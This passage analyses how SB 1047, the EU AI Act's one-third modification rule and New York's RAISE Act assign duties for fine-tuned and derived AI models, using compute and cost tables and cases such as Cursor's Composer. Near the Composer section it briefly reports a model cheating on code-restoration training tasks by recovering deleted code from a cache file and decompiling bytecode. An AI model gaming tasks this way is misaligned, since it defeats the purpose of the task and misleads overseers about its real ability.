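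The committee doubted that the original developer could guarantee a model's safety after others had trained it further with up to 3 × 10^25 operations. Leaked specifications suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, while OpenAI's guidance said that 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, were enough to start changing a model's behaviour, which is 65 million times less text. Changing a model's behaviour does not necessarily give it a new dangerous ability, but someone who only wants to remove its safeguards may not need to add one. The committee's remedy was to let a state agency revise both compute thresholds from 2027 as evidence accumulated.

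The $10 million condition came last. A July summary by the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) describes the 3 × 10^25 line without mentioning any cost. The condition was in place by the time the bill neared its final votes, after the Assembly Appropriations Committee had made amendments that Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) calls significant. It was most likely meant to reassure start-up founders, who all know whether they have spent $10 million but rarely know how many operations they use.

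### Who was responsible under the final text

The bill that the California Legislature passed defined two kinds of covered model for the period until 2027. The first was a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The second was a covered model fine-tuned with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. Both costs were based on the developer's reasonable assessment of average cloud prices when the training or fine-tuning began. A developer was any person, including a group acting in concert, who did either the training or the fine-tuning.

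Covered model derivatives included unmodified copies, copies changed by means other than fine-tuning, copies combined with other software, and copies with fine-tuning below the line. The base model's developer had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives caused or materially enabled a critical harm. Before training, the developer needed a written safety protocol, protection against theft and a way to shut the model down. The protocol had to include tests of what others might do by modifying the model. Before release, the developer had to assess the model and add safeguards. It could not release the model if the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An outside auditor would check the developer's compliance every year from 2026.

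Some duties were limited by the developer's control. The developer had to be able to shut down only those copies it controlled, and it had to report safety incidents only for its own model and the derivatives it controlled. If someone else downloaded the parameters and fine-tuned them for $1,000, the original developer didn't have to monitor or recall the result, but it had to consider that possibility before publishing the parameters.

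The final definition of derivatives also seems to have contained a drafting mistake. It covered copies fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeded $10 million. Read literally, this excluded every fine-tune that cost less. At $2 per chip-hour, $10 million buys 7.1 × 10^24 operations, so only models fine-tuned with between 7.1 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25 operations would have qualified. The definition would have left out the ordinary fine-tunes that open-source developers were worried about.

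Supporters read it differently. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which favours the bill, describes a derivative simply as a copy or modified version of a covered model. Even on the literal reading, the base developer had to test for dangerous modifications, and a cheap fine-tune built into an app might have counted as a copy combined with other software. A court would have had to decide how much responsibility the base developer still had.

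### When the dollar conditions would have mattered

Each line required both enough operations and enough money, so the harder condition to meet decided the matter. At $2 per chip-hour, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $42 million, more than four times the $10 million condition. Any fine-tuner that reached the compute line had already passed the cost line. The reverse holds only at a very low price:

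3 × 10^25 ÷ (989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 21 million chip-hours

$10 million ÷ 21 million chip-hours ≈ $0.47 per chip-hour

At a price below 47 cents, a firm could use 3 × 10^25 operations for less than $10 million. Its model would have cost too little to be a covered model and used too much compute to be a derivative.

The main definition was much closer to its reversal point. The same calculation gives a reversal price of $1.42 for that definition's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million. Both reversal prices change with the training method.

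| Training method | Cost of 10^26 at $2 | $100 million condition decides below | Cost of 3 × 10^25 at $2 | $10 million condition decides below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, 40% utilisation | $140 million | $1.42 | $42 million | $0.47 |
| 8-bit, 40% utilisation | $70 million | $2.85 | $21 million | $0.95 |
| 16-bit, 15% utilisation | $374 million | $0.53 | $112 million | $0.18 |

Mowshowitz thought the $100 million condition had in effect nullified the 10^26 line. He cited rough estimates by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that 10^26 operations cost $70 million, or $110 million on older A100 chips. The table shows that he was right about efficient 8-bit training and wrong about 16-bit training at the same price. For a developer using 8-bit numbers, the choice of price index could determine whether the bill applied. A run of 10^26 operations would cost $96 million at the completed-rental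 price of October 2026, $2.74, but $124 million at the advertised price of $3.53. The bill specified the "average market price" and left the developer to assess it.

Over time, the dollar conditions would have become harder to meet than the compute conditions. If a dollar buys 1.37 times as much computing each year, the cost of 10^26 operations falls from $140 million to $100 million in about a year, and the cost of 3 × 10^25 falls from $42 million to $10 million in about four and a half years. Inflation adjustments, which the bill required from 2026, would have made both dates slightly earlier.

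The $10 million condition's one use from the start was to limit the regulator. The agency could lower the compute thresholds but not the dollar amounts. If it had cut the fine-tuning threshold to 10^24 operations, a firm at that level would have spent only $1.4 million, at $2 per chip-hour, and remained exempt. At that price, the agency could not have regulated fine-tuning below about 7 × 10^24 operations, or models trained from scratch below about 7 × 10^25. This protected small developers from a future agency, but it also meant that California would have needed another law to match the EU's threshold of 10^25.

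### Three developers

Suppose a company has published an open model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and is well above both the compute and cost thresholds in the main definition. A start-up fine-tunes it on legal documents, and a large firm retrains it heavily to write software. A third firm does as much retraining as the large firm, but on a base that took only 6 × 10^25 operations to train.

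| | Start-up | Large firm | Third firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's compute | 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^25 |
| Own compute | 1 × 10^23 | 5 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 |
| Own cost at $2 | $140,000 | $70 million | $70 million |
| Cumulative compute | 2.001 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^26 |
| Developer under SB 1047? | No | Yes | Unclear |

The start-up would have had no duties as a developer, even though its model's cumulative compute is twice the main threshold. It could have spent 70 times as much and still been exempt. A rule based on a developer's own compute should exempt small companies in this way.

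The large firm would have become the developer of a new covered model, with its own protocol, tests and audits. Responsibility would have passed to it because it spent $70 million on computing, regardless of how the retraining changed the model's abilities. The maximum penalty for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the compute used to train the covered model, but it was unclear whether this included the compute used to train the base. The large firm's maximum penalty could have been $7 million, counting only its own work, or $35 million with the base included.

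The third firm's position is the hardest to determine. The bill defined fine-tuning as adjusting a covered model or a covered model derivative, and this base was neither, so the separate threshold for fine-tuning didn't apply. The firm's model was covered only if it had been "trained using" more than 10^26 operations. Counting the base gives 1.1 × 10^26 operations and $154 million, enough to meet both the compute and cost conditions. Counting only the firm's own work gives half the necessary compute and $70 million, which meets neither.

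The definition of a developer favours the narrower count, because it referred to a person who trains a model using enough compute and money, and the third firm didn't do that by itself. The definition of a covered model favours the broader count, because it described the model's training without mentioning who did it. Read literally, the two definitions together could produce a covered model with no developer. On the narrower count, two firms that each spent $70 million would have had completely different duties because of what others had spent on their base models.

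This can happen with current models. Cursor reportedly did 85% of the training of Composer 2.5, which is built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Kimi K2.5 would have needed about 520 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations, and Moonshot very likely used far fewer. The fine-tuning line could never apply to a base below 10^26 operations, however much further training a company did.

The bill's definitions fitted two other kinds of derived model poorly. If one company added 2 × 10^25 operations to a covered model and a second company added the same amount to the result, neither would reach the line alone, but their combined total would pass it. The second company's model would then have too much fine-tuning to be a derivative of the original, so it was uncertain whether anyone would be responsible for it. A model distilled from a covered model's answers, as s1-32B was from Gemini's, contains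 no copy of that model, so the bill would have treated it as a new model and counted only its own training.

### Did the bill spare start-ups?

Supporters said that the bill's fixed line did separate small developers from large ones. The *Section-By-Section Summary* states that anyone who fine-tuned a model with less than $10 million of compute was not a developer and had no obligations. *SB 1047* (2024), a briefing from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, gives the same two pairs of thresholds. Once the $100 million condition was in the bill, Mowshowitz considered it nonsense to claim that it would affect academics or small businesses. The Assembly committee said that no existing model was near the main compute threshold and estimated that the most advanced ones had used about a tenth of the compute needed to reach it.

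This accurately described who had legal duties. The bill would not have covered any of the derived models made by DeepSeek, Sakana AI, TNG or the s1 team. But a rule that applies only to a start-up's supplier can still affect the start-up. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that base developers might be liable for uses they couldn't control, and that this would discourage them from releasing open models. It wanted users who intended harm to be liable. If the Chamber was right about the incentive, start-ups that the bill didn't cover would have lost access to the most capable base models.

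The final text softened this considerably. Developers owed reasonable care rather than a guarantee. A critical harm did not count if an ordinary person could reasonably have obtained the same information elsewhere, or if the developer's creation or release of the model had not materially enabled it. But other provisions made release riskier. The bill voided any contract that shifted liability to someone else in exchange for access to the developer's products, so a base developer could not have used its licence to make a start-up pay for the consequences of fine-tuning. That protected the start-up but gave the base developer less reason to publish the parameters.

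Mowshowitz answered the open-source objection by arguing that safeguards on an open model are easy to remove, so if any modification ended the original developer's responsibility, the developer would never have to answer for anything serious. This is persuasive for small modifications, where nearly all of the dangerous ability comes from the base, but weaker near the line, where somebody else has spent $40 million changing the model. The disagreement is about whether a developer can foresee what others will do with its model, and the committee's figures on fine-tuning gave reason to doubt that it can.

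The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, argued that the bill created a different incentive by favouring the largest existing models, and anything built on them, over new models trained from scratch. This was partly right, because a firm with $30 million to spend could fine-tune a covered model and leave the base developer with the duties. But the same firm would also have been exempt if it had trained a new model, so the advantage would have mattered only to firms able to spend more than $100 million.

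*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025), by Qiu, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, describes a game between a "generalist", which builds a base model and chooses how openly to release it, and a "specialist", which chooses how much to invest in fine-tuning it. The regulator decides how open a model must be to count as open-source and what penalty applies otherwise. They find that the base model's initial performance determines when a higher penalty or a stricter definition will significantly change the generalist's decision.

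Their threshold measures openness, not compute, so their result can't predict what SB 1047 would have done. It also rewards open release, which SB 1047 made riskier for the developer. Their analysis is still useful because it shows how a rule aimed at one company changes what the other does. The same reasoning suggests that, under SB 1047, some specialists would have stopped just short of the line. A firm planning 3.2 × 10^25 operations could have cut its training by 7%, avoided the audits and left the base developer responsible for the model. A base developer that foresaw this would have had more reason to keep its parameters private, or to sell fine-tuning only through its own servers, where it could watch what customers did.

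### Newsom's veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, said the central question was whether to regulate models by their development cost and compute or by their actual risks. He objected that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards even to basic functions if a large model performed them. He didn't mention fine-tuning or the responsibility of base developers.

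Derived models give Newsom's first objection some support, since SB 1047 would have missed both s1-32B and its base. But s1-32B's largest gains were in competition maths, and Newsom offered no example of a small model capable of mass casualties. His argument also conflicts with his concern for innovation. Less than two weeks before the veto, he said he was weighing the bill's possible "chilling effect" on the industry, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2024). Yet if size is a poor guide to risk, a regulator has to examine small models too, and their developers are least able to pay for it.

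The objection about settings is less convincing for SB 1047, which dealt with weapons, major cyberattacks and serious crimes by AI systems, rather than the errors and bias that can make a hospital or a bank a high-risk setting. Someone who wants help with a weapon can use a general chatbot or a downloaded copy of a model, so the model's abilities matter more than the setting its developer intended.

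Newsom agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he wanted any framework to keep pace with the technology and rest on evidence about how AI systems were developing. SB 1047 partly provided for this. The agency had to update both compute thresholds every year and consider which models had proved likely to enable critical harm, but it could not change the dollar amounts. It therefore could not have covered a dangerous model that cost $60 million to train from scratch, even with the evidence Newsom wanted. The state's next attempt, SB 53, was a narrower law about transparency.

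## The European Union's one-third rule for modified models

SB 1047 used a fixed amount of fine-tuning to decide when a new developer became responsible for a model, but the European Union uses a proportion. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally takes on duties of its own if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. This sorts companies by how much compute they use relative to the original training, not by their size. About $47,000 of training can cross the threshold for a small base model, while $40 million can fall short for a very large one.

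### The test and its fallback

The AI Act places its duties on a model's "provider", meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. One of the Act's recitals recognises that a company can modify a model into a new one, but the Act doesn't specify when that company becomes a provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill this gap. A downstream modifier becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an "indicative criterion" for such a change, the Commission uses

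compute used for the modification > ⅓ × training compute of the original model

When a modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations if the original model carries systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 if it doesn't. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* lists these two fixed amounts as though they were the ordinary rule, which could lead a firm far below its actual threshold to think it had crossed it.

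The fallback threshold is almost always stricter than one based on the original model's actual training compute. Llama 3.3 70B took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations to train, so its one-third threshold is 2.1 × 10^24. If a modifier treated the training compute as unknown, the threshold would be 3.3 × 10^22, about 60 times lower. Modifiers therefore have good reason to estimate the original compute, and for most open-weight models they can do so from the number of parameters and a rough number of training tokens.

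The guidelines don't bind providers or courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a law firm's analysis, notes that factors other than compute could make a change significant. Fine-tuning s1-32B roughly doubled its base model's score on a maths competition with 1.3 millionths of the base's compute, which could arguably count as a significant change in capability. The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats the one-third threshold as firmer, saying that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third of the original model's training compute. A team like the one behind s1-32B is therefore very unlikely to face duties in practice, although the wording of the guidelines allows for them.

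### Why the Commission chose a proportion

The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* quotes a Commission spokesperson saying that many European businesses modify existing models instead of developing their own, and that a small modification should not burden them unduly. The Commission also draws on the EU's general guidance on product rules, under which a product can count as new after important changes to its performance, purpose or type.

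The Commission expects a modification above the one-third threshold to matter for three reasons. Regulators and companies that build on the model may need to know what has changed. The modifier has probably used a lot of new data, which can raise copyright questions. If the original model carries systemic risk, its provider can't reasonably foresee how so much additional training will alter that risk. The Commission offers no experiment or calculation to support the choice of one-third, which is more than twice the 15% that Pistillo and Villalobos derived from scaling laws. It expects few modifiers to cross the threshold at present and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

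The case for a proportion, as opposed to a fixed amount, rests on the usual formula for training compute. If a model has P parameters, its developer trained it on D tokens and a modifier trains it on another d tokens, then

modification ÷ original = (6 × P × d) ÷ (6 × P × D) = d ÷ D

Because the number of parameters cancels out, the test for ordinary further training is whether the modifier used more than a third as many tokens as the original developer. Under a fixed threshold, training on the same extra text could put the modifier of a large model over the threshold and leave the modifier of a small one under it, but the Commission wants to treat the two equally.

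The rule still treats base models unequally if their developers used different amounts of data. The Commission's annex includes one model with 2.5 billion parameters trained on 12 trillion tokens and another with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 36 trillion. A developer modifying the larger model would reach the one-third threshold after training it on 4 trillion tokens. Reaching it with the smaller model would take 12 trillion tokens and about twice as much compute.

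The costs below use the standard conversion.

| Base model's compute | Modification needed to cross the line | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^22 | $47,000 |
| 6.3 × 10^24 (Llama 3.3 70B) | 2.1 × 10^24 | $2.9 million |
| 1 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 | $4.7 million |
| 1 × 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | $47 million |
| 1 × 10^27 | 3.3 × 10^26 | $468 million |

Reaching SB 1047's fixed threshold would have cost about $42 million with any base model the bill covered. Under the EU rule, a university laboratory that spends $60,000 retraining a small model becomes a provider, but a bank that spends $2.5 million retraining Llama does not. The fixed threshold is therefore better for identifying large developers.

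A proportion is better suited to deciding how far a model is still the original developer's work. If one company tests a model and another then trains it further on half as much data again, the first company's test results may no longer describe it. But the Commission's argument about foresight gets weaker as models grow. The one-third rule would leave the provider of a model trained with 10^27 FLOP answerable for it even after someone else had spent $400 million on retraining it. The Commission could reply that this much training changes a very large model no more than $4 million of training changes a model a hundredth the size. That is plausible when the extra training resembles the original pre-training, but much less so when it targets particular skills, since the reasoning training that turned DeepSeek's V3 into R1 used at most about 3% of V3's compute.

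### Light duties and full duties

A modifier's duties depend on whether the original model carries systemic risk. If it doesn't, the Commission limits those duties to the modification. The modifier must document what it changed, adopt a copyright policy for the data it added and publish a summary of that data. A company based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

Modifiers who release their model and its parameters under a free and open-source licence do not have to provide the documentation or appoint a representative, but they still need the copyright policy and the data summary. The Commission does not count a licence as free and open-source if it requires companies with more than a certain number of users to get extra permission, as Llama 3.3's does. Even a small modifier would lose the exemption if it passed those terms on.

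If the original model carries systemic risk, a modifier above the one-third threshold has the full set of duties, including evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents. It must notify the Commission within two weeks and give its compute estimate to two significant figures. A modifier can try to show that its model isn't among the most advanced, a standard that rises as the field progresses. The modifier can't rely on safeguards it has added, because the Commission regards those as ways of managing the risk, not as evidence that there is none.

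Modifiers can also reach the full duties from a base without systemic risk. A modifier that counts as a provider must include the base's compute when deciding whether its model passes 10^25 operations. The cheapest way to both become a provider and reach that total is to start from a base of 7.5 × 10^24 operations and add 2.5 × 10^24, which costs about $3.5 million. A company that spends less than that on its own training won't have the full duties unless the Commission singles out its model. This $3.5 million minimum protects small developers more than the one-third line does, since the lighter duties can begin at $47,000 of training.

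The two conditions also leave a gap. Suppose a company adds 2 × 10^24 operations to a base that took 9 × 10^24. This adds 22%, so the company isn't a provider by the compute criterion. But the total, 1.1 × 10^25 operations, is above the threshold for systemic risk. The original provider doesn't have to count the additional training, because it counts only work that it does itself or that others do on its behalf. Nobody would have the full duties for this model unless the Commission decided that the change was significant anyway. The same can happen with any base between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25.

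### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to fine model providers since 2 August 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, it can now inspect models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for any company with turnover below €500 million, however small.

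The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers, has started cautiously. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk. It has also set up a complaint tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Office's policy is to hold technical discussions first and use formal powers when those fail.

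The procedural rules for fines were still in draft in October 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* that the draft gives the AI Office five years to impose a fine, and that six kinds of investigative step would each restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. A modifier whose compute is close to the one-third threshold would be wise to keep its compute records for at least ten years.

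There is no sign yet of a case against a modifier or a change to the one-third threshold. BioDiritto's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers* (2025) dates the guidelines' formal enactment to November 2025. The European Commission's web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* listed no revision in April 2026.

### What the annex counts

An annex to the guidelines explains how to measure training compute, and it uses two definitions. For a model without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute that directly contributes to changing the model's parameters. To decide whether a model has systemic risk, it counts the cumulative total, which as a general rule includes all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The annex gives examples for the cumulative total:

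| Compute used for | Counted? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and other changes to the parameters | Yes |
| Training existing weights that the developer merged or started from | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that isn't public, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | No |
| Training the parent model in distillation | No |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No |
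| Failed data experiments and exploratory research | No |
| Evaluation and red-teaming | No |
| Recomputation to save memory | No |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it counts the compute for all 100, because it needed them all to find those 10.

Under these rules, the training compute of DeepSeek's distilled Llama is about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, although the total for all the models behind it came to within 2% of 10^25. Nearly all of the compute that counts went into training the original Llama, which is included because DeepSeek started from its weights. The training of V3 and R1 doesn't count because they were the teachers. Generating their answers does count, since DeepSeek kept them private, but it took too little compute to matter. DeepSeek's part of the total is about 0.1%, so by the compute criterion it isn't a provider of a new model.

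Leaving out the compute used to train teacher models helps small developers in particular, because a start-up that trains its model on a much larger model's answers doesn't have to find out how another company trained the larger one. But it also leaves out the compute that contributes most to a distilled model's capabilities, so the cumulative count is a better indicator of capability for fine-tuned and merged models than for distilled ones.

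The treatment of synthetic data gives companies an odd incentive to publish it. The Commission leaves the compute used to generate publicly available synthetic data out of the count, because developers may be unable to tell such data apart from other public text. A company that used a lot of compute to generate training data could therefore lower its count by making the data public. Its competitors could then use the data too, which is a serious drawback, although a company that already publishes its models might not mind.

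The two definitions can give different compute counts for RL. The cumulative total includes the compute used to generate trial answers, since they are private synthetic data. When the base has no systemic risk, the one-third line counts only compute that "directly" contributes to changing the parameters, and it is less clear whether generating the answers does. RL takes roughly ten operations per parameter for each token, and on a strict reading only the six that update the model would count. A modifier whose RL came to 50% of the base's compute by the full count would then be at 30%, just under the line.

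The annex allows any method of estimation that the provider believes is accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports. That margin is far larger than the 2% gap that mattered for DeepSeek's model. A developer could honestly report 9.9 × 10^24 operations for a model that took 1.28 × 10^25. The one-third test is even less certain because it combines two estimates. If both are off by the full 30% in opposite directions, a modifier who calculates a share of exactly one third might actually have used between 18% and 62%. Providers can't just pick the lowest number in the range, because they must use their best judgement and document their assumptions. The Commission could still find it hard to prove that a modifier slightly above the line should have known it was over.

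The annex is stricter than the Frontier Model Forum's method in that the Commission's chip-time formula corrects for utilisation. For Llama, it therefore gives a total close to the estimate from parameters and tokens, whereas the Forum's simpler formula gives 2.5 × 10^25.

### Chains of small modifications

The one-third test compares a modification with "the original model", which is easy to identify when only one company has modified it. Suppose one firm adds 2 × 10^24 operations to Llama 3.3 70B and publishes the result, and a second firm adds another 2 × 10^24 to that. Each spends about $2.8 million. The final model has a cumulative total of 1.03 × 10^25, above the threshold for systemic risk. Whether the second firm is a provider depends on how the Commission reads its own rule:

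| Comparison | Original's compute | Modification | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second firm's work against Llama | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | 32% |
| Second firm's work against the first firm's model | 8.3 × 10^24 | 2 × 10^24 | 24% |
| Both firms' work against Llama | 6.3 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^24 | 63% |

Only the last comparison makes anyone a provider. If the original model is whichever one a firm downloads, the threshold also rises with each modification. Eight firms in turn could each add 33% to the training compute of the model they downloaded, multiplying the total almost tenfold, without any of them crossing the threshold.

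Treating Llama as the original fits the guidelines best. The first firm didn't change the model enough to become its provider, so in the Commission's terms the model is still Meta's. It is less clear whether the second firm should have to count the first firm's work. If it did, the total would reflect how much the model had changed since Meta tested it. But then a hobbyist who spent $10 on fine-tuning the final model would also be at 63% and become the provider of a model that others had spent millions on. The test in the guidelines is whether the modifier's own changes were significant, which is a good reason to count only each firm's own work. That protects small developers at the end of a chain, but it leaves no one responsible for the combined changes.

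One firm can also modify a model many times in a row, and Orrick notes that the guidelines don't specify whether it must add the modifications together. This matters in practice for Cursor, whose product page *Composer* describes training its own models on real user interactions and releasing an improved version several times a day. If each version were a separate modification, none would come near the one-third threshold. The Commission treats everything an original provider does after pre-training as work on the same model, and it would be consistent to add up a modifier's work in the same way. Otherwise any firm could avoid the threshold by splitting its work into small releases.

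Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) emphasises that the one-third test applies only to downstream companies, not to the original provider. DeepSeek's R1 therefore counts as a later stage of V3, and would do so even if DeepSeek had used ten times V3's compute to make it. This does not reduce DeepSeek's duties, because it was already the provider and must keep adding to its cumulative compute total.

Merged models don't have a single original. TNG's R1T2 Chimera has three parents, and the guidelines don't explain which parent's training compute a modifier should use to calculate the one-third threshold. The choice doesn't matter for TNG, because merging took almost no compute, far below a third of what was used to train any of the parents. It would matter for a firm that merged several models of different sizes and then trained the result.

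### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

Most of the derived models discussed so far are far below the one-third line, but Composer 2, which Cursor (since renamed Grok Build) released in March 2026, is far above it. Cursor didn't say at launch that it had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Users noticed references to Kimi, and Cursor then confirmed the connection, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, said that about a quarter of the final model's compute came from the base and the rest from Cursor's own training. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot also confirmed that Kimi K2.5 was the foundation and described Cursor's access as part of an authorised commercial partnership.

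Robinson's figure lets us apply the one-third test without knowing how much compute Moonshot used. If the base model accounted for a quarter of the total compute, Cursor used three times as much as went into the base, which is nine times the one-third threshold. Even if only 60% of Cursor's compute counted, as under the strict reading of RL, it would still be 1.8 times the base's.

The other thresholds require an estimate of the base. Kimi K2.5 is an extended version of an earlier model, Kimi K2, which Moonshot trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to Digital Applied (2026). It uses 32 billion parameters for each token, so

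Kimi K2: 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15.5 × 10^12) ≈ 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP

Cursor later published a chart of the compute behind Composer 2.5, which has the same base. According to besthub.dev's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5*, 15% of that compute went into the base, half for Kimi K2 and half for Kimi K2.5. If the shares are equal, extending K2 into K2.5 took another 3.0 × 10^24 operations, bringing the base's total to 6.0 × 10^24.

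| | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's compute | 6.0 × 10^24 | 6.0 × 10^24 |
| One-third line | 2.0 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^24 |
| Cursor's own compute | 1.8 × 10^25 | 3.4 × 10^25 |
| Cumulative compute | 2.4 × 10^25 | 4.0 × 10^25 |
| Above 10^25? | Yes | Yes |
| Above 10^26? | No | No |
| Cost of Cursor's own compute at the standard conversion | $25 million | $48 million |

Composer 2's total would exceed 10^25 with any base above 2.5 × 10^24, and Kimi K2's training alone took more than that. The result for the American threshold of 10^26 is also fairly safe. A social media post, *cursor is at frontier scale, both in terms of performance and compute* (elie, 2026), compares Composer 2.5's budget to training a model with 200 billion active parameters on 56 trillion tokens, which comes to 6.7 × 10^25. That is well above the estimate in the table but still below the threshold.

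The dollar figures are much rougher. RL uses chips inefficiently, which would raise the cost, but Cursor trained on newer chips than the H100 and did much of the computation with 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, which would lower it. The Commission counts an operation the same way at any precision, so using lower precision doesn't reduce the compute total.

If Cursor offers Composer 2 in the EU, even only as part of an app, the guidelines make Cursor the provider of a new model that the Commission presumes to carry systemic risk. Kimi K2.5 is probably below 10^25 FLOP, so Cursor's full duties come from the cumulative training compute rather than the base model's status. On these estimates, Cursor's own training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP even without Moonshot's.

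Cursor could contest this in two ways. First, it could argue that Composer 2 isn't general-purpose, since the Commission excludes models that can do only a narrow set of tasks well, such as transcribing speech or playing chess. Cursor describes Composer 2 as a specialised model. But the Commission counts code as text, and a model that plans long projects, runs commands and searches the web is hard to compare with one that transcribes speech.

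The other is to argue that the model isn't among the most advanced. Cursor's own report makes that difficult, because it presents Composer 2 as a "frontier-level coding model". These are its results in percent, with the scores that Cursor measured for the base and for OpenAI's GPT-5.4:

| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench (Cursor's own tasks) | 36.0 | 61.3 | 63.9 |
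| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 61.7 | 66.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.7 | 76.8 |

The scores also help show whether the one-third line picks out significant changes. Composer 2 gained 25 points over its base on CursorBench, whose tasks come from Cursor's own engineers. It gained less than 9 points on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of fixing software bugs, and Moonshot's own figure for Kimi K2.5 on that test is 73.0, almost the same as Composer 2's score. Cursor used three times the base's compute, and the model became much better at the work Cursor trained it for, with less clear gains elsewhere.

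Cursor also found that RL improved both the model's average result and its best result over several attempts. Yue and colleagues had found that RL mostly made models more reliable at problems their bases could already solve. If Cursor's result holds up, large-scale RL can add abilities that tests of the base model would not have revealed. That would support the Commission's view that an original provider can't foresee the effects of so much additional training.

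Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (2026) reports a more specific example. During training, the model found ways to cheat on tasks that asked it to restore deleted code. In one case it recovered part of a deleted function by working out the format of a leftover cache file. In another it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor discovered this with its own monitoring tools. Moonshot could hardly have tested for behaviour that emerged in another company's training environment.

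Two of Cursor's training methods are hard to fit into the annex. For some of Composer 2.5's training, the teacher was the same model with a hint added to its instructions. The annex excludes the compute used to train a distillation parent, even when the parent is the model being assessed. Read literally, that could exclude the model's own training, but the sensible reading is that a developer needn't count it twice. Cursor also trains on its customers' sessions. The answers in those sessions are private, machine-written data, so the compute used to serve customers might count as training compute. A popular product's total would then keep rising as people used it.

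Here the EU rule identifies a company that can spend tens of millions of dollars on training and whose work changed the model substantially. SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold would not have covered it. Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. If that means ten times Composer 2.5's total, the new model will take about 4 × 10^26 operations, well above the American threshold, and there will be no base model's compute to separate from Cursor's own.

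## New York and California: from training cost to company revenue

SB 1047 and the EU's rule both classify a developer by how much training it did. California has also used company revenue since January 2026, and New York will do so from January 2027. Both states identify frontier models by a threshold of 10^26 training operations, but the heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A company's revenue doesn't depend on how it made its model, so nobody has to divide training costs among developers. Regulators still have to decide whose operations count towards 10^26. A laboratory that has raised billions from investors but has little revenue can also avoid most of the duties.

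### The RAISE Act as passed in June 2025

New York started with training cost. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, defined a frontier model as either a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or a model distilled from such a model at a compute cost above $5 million. Only a "large developer" had duties, meaning a person that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models.

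A large developer had to publish a safety protocol and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as the death or serious injury of 100 people from a biological weapon. Universities were exempt for academic research.

The Act defined compute cost as the cost of a model's final training run at average published cloud prices. The first version, from March 2025, had included all the compute used in training. The narrower definition protected anyone who modified an existing model. Suppose a company publishes an open model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, and a start-up fine-tunes it with 10^23. More than 10^26 operations have gone into the result, but the final run cost only about $140,000, so the new model doesn't meet the $100 million condition. A version that a large firm retrained for $70 million wouldn't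 meet it either.

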